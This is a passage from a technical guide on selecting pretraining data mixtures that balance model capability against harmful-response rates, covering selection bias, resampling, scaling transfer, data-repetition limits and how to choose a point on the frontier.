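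The most direct remedy is to train each candidate again with a new seed and judge it only by the new score. Averaging the new score with the old one would leave half the bias, 0.77 points in the example. Training every mixture with four seeds from the start would also leave 0.77 points, and would take 40 runs instead of 10. Extra runs are usually better used on the few mixtures that look undominated, plus one or two just behind them whose scores may be low by chance.

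Fresh test questions take much less compute, but they only remove luck in the choice of questions. A model that turned out unusually safe because of its seed will look safe on the new questions too. Xu and colleagues measured the error due to question choice by ranking models on half of each benchmark and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points, and a statistical correction reduced this to 0.73. The bias falls with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. The developer should set some questions aside before the search begins, because questions used to choose the candidates are no longer fresh.

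If the frontier came from response surfaces, it may include mixtures that no model has been trained on. Training models on three or four of these mixtures gives an estimate of how optimistic the predictions are. If each measured score is about two points worse than predicted, the predictions for the rest of the frontier are probably too optimistic by a similar amount.

Smith and Winkler's own remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. For instance, if the standard deviation is two points for the mixtures' true scores and one point for the noise, four-fifths of the variance in measured scores is real. A mixture that scores three points above average is probably about 2.4 points better. Ben-Haim objects that the prior has to come from somewhere. With repeat seeds, the developer can estimate its variance by subtracting the variance between seeds from the total variance between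 runs. This adjustment takes no compute, but it can't replace a fresh run of the mixture the developer intends to use.

Fresh runs can't fix a search that was misdirected by scores that were high by chance. In a test problem in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021), a search that treated noisy scores as exact ended with a frontier whose points were clumped together, and rerunning those points would not have filled the gaps.

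### How often a mixture stays undominated

A developer who publishes a frontier should report how confident they are in each point. One way is to resample the test prompts with replacement, using the same sample for every mixture, pick one of each mixture's seeds at random, and find which mixtures are undominated. The developer repeats the whole procedure a few thousand times and reports how often each mixture is undominated.

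The table does this for the five invented runs, assuming 500 prompts per run, independent errors, and negligible error in the capability scores. The last column adds variation between seeds in the harmful-response rate, with a standard deviation of three percentage points.

| Run | Undominated, prompt noise only | Undominated, prompt and seed noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 100% |
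| C | 98% | 87% |
| D | 0% | 1% |
| E | 100% | over 99% |

C no longer looks almost certain to be on the frontier once the developer accounts for variation between seeds. Even 87% is not the probability that C is truly undominated, because the resampling starts from the measured scores and so carries over any chance error in them.

Ordinary resampling is also unreliable when several options are nearly tied. Xu and colleagues therefore drew only 268 of the 500 software tasks each time, which makes the noise larger than the gaps between scores. The tied leaders finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place model in 26.4%. Their proof covers rankings on a single score. Nobody appears to have extended it to dominance on several scores, so percentages for a frontier are approximate.

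For mixtures that have not been trained, the developer can resample the fitted surfaces instead. *Stochastic Multi-objective Optimization on a Budget* (2017) treats the frontier as uncertain and uses a Gaussian process to model that uncertainty from noisy observations. Drawing many plausible surfaces gives a band of frontiers, which is wide where there were few runs.

Sometimes an experiment can only narrow the best mixture to a range. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, looked for the best blend of web text and WikiText, a small collection of good Wikipedia articles. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, 15% WikiText gave the lowest loss. By resampling the validation text, they found that they could not distinguish 15% from 20%, but could rule out 10% as the best.

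### From small models to large ones

Even a confirmed frontier describes small models. To apply it to larger ones, RegMix relies on what the survey by Chen and colleagues calls rank invariance, the assumption that mixtures keep roughly the same order as the model grows. The correlations reported earlier between proxies and one-billion-parameter models support this assumption. *Domain2Vec* (2025) also supports it, finding that the order of mixtures of two corpora barely changed between models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters on the same validation set, although it differed greatly between validation sets. However, the mixtures were 20 percentage points apart, so the result is little evidence that close neighbours on a frontier would keep their order.

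*MergeMix* describes a larger test, in which a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a manually tuned one at 16 billion parameters. The chosen mixture was therefore a good one, but another might have been better still at that size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) gives direct evidence that the best mixture can change with model size. It found that the best share of knowledge text grew in larger models, while the best shares of mathematics and code shrank.

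Scaling laws offer a way to predict such shifts. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, began with a formula they call additive:

L = E + 1 / Σᵢ Cᵢwᵢ^γᵢ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss on a target domain, wᵢ is the share of training domain i, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to small runs. Only the second term depends on the mixture, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. In the joint formula, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with scale.

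In an invented example, mixture P has a loss of 2.00 that scale can't remove, plus 0.50 that shrinks as the model grows, while mixture Q has 1.95 plus 0.60. P is better in the small model, at 2.50 against 2.55. If α is 0.3, making the model 100 times larger divides the second part by about four. Q is then better, at 2.10 against 2.13, a reversal that the additive formula can't represent.

If the additive formula held for every objective, using a larger model would shift every mixture's score on a given objective by the same amount. As with merged models, this shift would not change which mixtures are undominated, but it could move a mixture's score across a fixed limit.

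Shukor and colleagues fitted both formulas to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to predict the losses of models with three billion. With the additive formula, the average error was 0.31% for the web corpus C4 but 4.45% for Wikipedia. On a loss of 2, an error of 4.45% is about 0.09, which could hide the difference in loss between two neighbouring mixtures. The joint formula halved the error for Wikipedia but doubled it for GitHub code. It therefore makes sense to use held-out runs to choose the formula separately for each objective.

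They then trained seven-billion-parameter models on the recommended mixtures, and the MMLU scores depended on which loss the mixture was chosen to minimize. Training on the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss over the training domains gave a score of 32. The mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality alignment data, gave 37, and the corpus's default mixture gave 25. In their experiments with text and images, the joint formula predicted that larger models should be trained on more text, yet mixtures from the two formulas performed about equally well. So even if the best mixture changes with scale, ignoring that change may not hurt performance much.

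These laws have limits that matter for safety text. They predict only losses, and they assume that no text repeats. Every domain also made up at least about 10% of each training mixture, whereas a developer may want to compare shares of 1% and 3%.

Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, compared nine baseline mixing methods at six compute budgets, with models of up to 4.1 billion parameters. They ran the comparison once with plentiful data and once with every source cut down so that text repeated as often as it would in a run of 1.6 trillion tokens. Nearly uniform mixtures did well with plentiful data and badly with scarce data, while mixtures close to the sources' natural proportions did the opposite. UniMax, which spreads tokens as evenly as a cap on repetition allows, was the best baseline in both settings. A ranking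 of mixtures can therefore change when the supply of text changes relative to the length of the run, even if model size has little effect.

### Transfer has to be checked for each objective

Proxy results that transfer well on one score may not transfer well on another. In the learning-rate study by Wang and colleagues, proxies trained at a standard learning rate ranked 23 datasets by average loss, and their rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with those of the larger models. For many individual domains and benchmarks, the correlation was close to zero or negative. A much lower learning rate improved nearly all of these correlations, though it doesn't suit safety tests, for the reason given earlier.

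A tiny proxy may also be unable to do the tasks that safety scores measure. It can't refuse a request that it doesn't understand, and it guesses on multiple-choice safety questions. With four options and 500 questions, guessing gives 25% with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the best of ten guessing models will score about 28% on average, and a developer who picks its mixture would be choosing based on noise.

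To check for this, the developer can train about five mixtures from different parts of the frontier at the proxy size and at one considerably larger size, with the same post-training, and compute the rank correlation between the two sizes separately for each objective. Five mixtures would fall into the same order by chance only once in 120 times, so full agreement is good evidence that the ranking transfers, but a middling correlation is weak evidence either way. If the capability ranking transfers and the safety ranking doesn't, the developer can still use small runs to rule out mixtures with poor capability, but needs larger runs to measure safety.

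It also helps to carry several candidates forward to the large model. Wang and colleagues tuned the large model on each dataset, then compared the best of a proxy's top few choices with the best dataset overall. With standard proxies and only a few choices, the loss could be more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* concludes that evidence for transfer across model scales is still limited. None of the transfer results above concerns a harmful-response rate.

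### Mixtures that need more text than exists

A mixture can do well in every proxy run and still be impractical for the final run. Suppose a developer has 2 billion tokens of safety text. A 3-billion-token proxy run with 5% safety text uses 150 million of those tokens without repeating any. A 1-trillion-token final run with the same mixture would need 50 billion, or 25 passes through all of the developer's safety text.

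The Olmix study by Chen and colleagues prevents this with a constraint on each domain:

wⱼ ≤ kNⱼ/R

Nⱼ is the number of available tokens in domain j, R is the length of the final run and k is the largest acceptable number of passes. With k = 4, the safety share in this example can be at most 0.8%.

Chen and colleagues tested where to apply the limit, again with k = 4. When they restricted only the proxy mixtures, the mixture chosen from the surface still repeated one domain five times. Restricting both the proxies and the final choice kept the mixture within the limit but gave a worse model, at 0.786 bits per byte. Restricting only the final choice worked best, at 0.765. They suggest that restricted proxies cover too little of the simplex to fit a good surface.

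The developer should apply the limit before removing dominated mixtures. Otherwise, the developer might discard several usable mixtures because one with 5% safety text dominates them, then discard that one too for violating the limit, leaving a gap in the frontier.

The right value of k is not settled, despite the common rule of four passes. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of one scarce source and one plentiful one. Loss on the scarce source was often lowest after 15 to 20 passes through it. They explain that the rule of four comes from training on a single repeated corpus, while in a mixture the plentiful source keeps supplying new text. Larger models reached lower losses but began to overfit after fewer passes. The models had at most 805 million parameters and were scored on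 loss, so these results may not predict how 20 passes through a set of refusals would affect behaviour.

Training on more text can work better than repeating a smaller set. When Sedova and colleagues relaxed a quality filter to keep the top 10% of documents rather than the top 1%, the loss on their target text after training on 30 billion tokens was 2.33 instead of 2.80. A developer short of safety text could likewise accept a wider range of documents or generate more.

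Repetition also affects which mixture looks best in a proxy run. Zhou and colleagues had 117 million tokens of WikiText and a target run of 3.74 billion tokens. In runs one-sixteenth as long, the best mixture for their largest model was WikiText alone, which meant only two passes over it. In the full run, that mixture would have meant 32 passes, and the best WikiText share was 15%, so the short runs were off by 85 percentage points. When they also cut WikiText to one-sixteenth of its size, so that each mixture repeated it as often as in the full run, the error fell to 10 points.

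In the safety example, matching the repetition would mean giving the 3-billion-token proxy only 6 million distinct tokens of safety text, which might be too few for a very small model. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, matching made the short-run predictions worse for 30-million-parameter models, which did best with about 24 passes and had too little distinct text left to learn from. Olmix also used proxies of this size, so a developer who needs to match heavy repetition should probably use larger ones. These results come from single runs, although repeating a few settings changed the loss by less than 0.01.

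### Choosing one mixture

Once the developer has removed unusable mixtures and confirmed the rest, the choice among them depends on value judgments. Suppose fresh runs reproduce the scores of A, B, C and E in the invented example.

A fixed safety limit is the simplest rule, and a limit of 25% on harmful responses selects E. The measured rate should be far enough below the limit to allow for noise. With 500 prompts, the upper 95% confidence bound for E is about 23%, so E passes. Whoever is accountable for the harm, such as a regulator, a company's board or a customer with legal duties, should set both the limit and the required confidence level, since the confidence level determines how often an unsafe model passes. The team that trains the models can estimate the error but has no special authority over either number.

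An agreed exchange rate sets the most capability error the developer will accept for each point of harm removed, and the developer keeps moving towards safety until the next step would exceed it. Moving from A to B adds 0.3 points of capability error for each point of harm removed, and moving from B to E adds 1.2. The developer would therefore choose B at a rate of 1 and E at a rate of 1.5. Shukor and colleagues allow for this kind of preference by putting importance weights on the predicted losses. The people responsible for the product and for its safety should agree on the rate after hearing from users who would bear the errors or the harm, and before seeing which mixture it selects.

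Some developers have neither a limit nor a rate, and look for the knee, the point after which reducing harm further adds much more error. One definition of the knee is the frontier point furthest below a straight line between the frontier's two ends. Here that point is B, whose harmful-response rate is 12 points below the line from A to E. In the next step after B, each point of harm removed adds 2.3 points of error, compared with 0.3 before B.

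The knee depends on where the frontier ends, though not on the units. If the search had also found the nearly useless run from earlier, with a capability error of 0.90 and a harmful-response rate of 0.15, the knee would move from B to E. Whoever decides how far the frontier extends is therefore making a value judgement, perhaps without noticing. The decision-makers should first set the worst capability and safety they would accept, and then treat the knee as a proposal. They may well reject B, because its harmful-response rate is still 40%.

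### Judging a published frontier

The symptoms below are reasons to ask for more evidence. Most have an innocent explanation as well.

| Symptom | Fault it may reveal |
|---|---|
| The frontier scores come from the same runs and questions that selected the points | Selection bias, so the points will probably get worse on a second run |
| Neighbouring points differ by less than repeat seeds do, or there are no repeat seeds | Noise that looks like a trade-off |
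| All safety scores come from base models, but users will get a chat model | Safety measured at the wrong stage |
| The safest model has almost no harmful responses, and nobody tested harmless requests | Over-refusal, or a model too weak to answer |
| The safety score ranks the models almost exactly as the capability score does | A safety test that mostly measures capability |
| The points cluster at the two ends, and the search used only weighted sums | A missed stretch of frontier where it curves inward |
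| One method wins on hypervolume, but only for some reference points | A comparison that rewards extreme models |
| Some points used more training tokens or a better-tuned learning rate than others | Differences in training effort credited to the mixture |
| The small models all score near chance, or all near zero, on a safety test | A proxy that can't show the effect |
| A domain's share times the length of the final run is many times the text available | A mixture that nobody can train as described |
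| The limit or the weights first appear after the results | A rule chosen to justify a favourite mixture |
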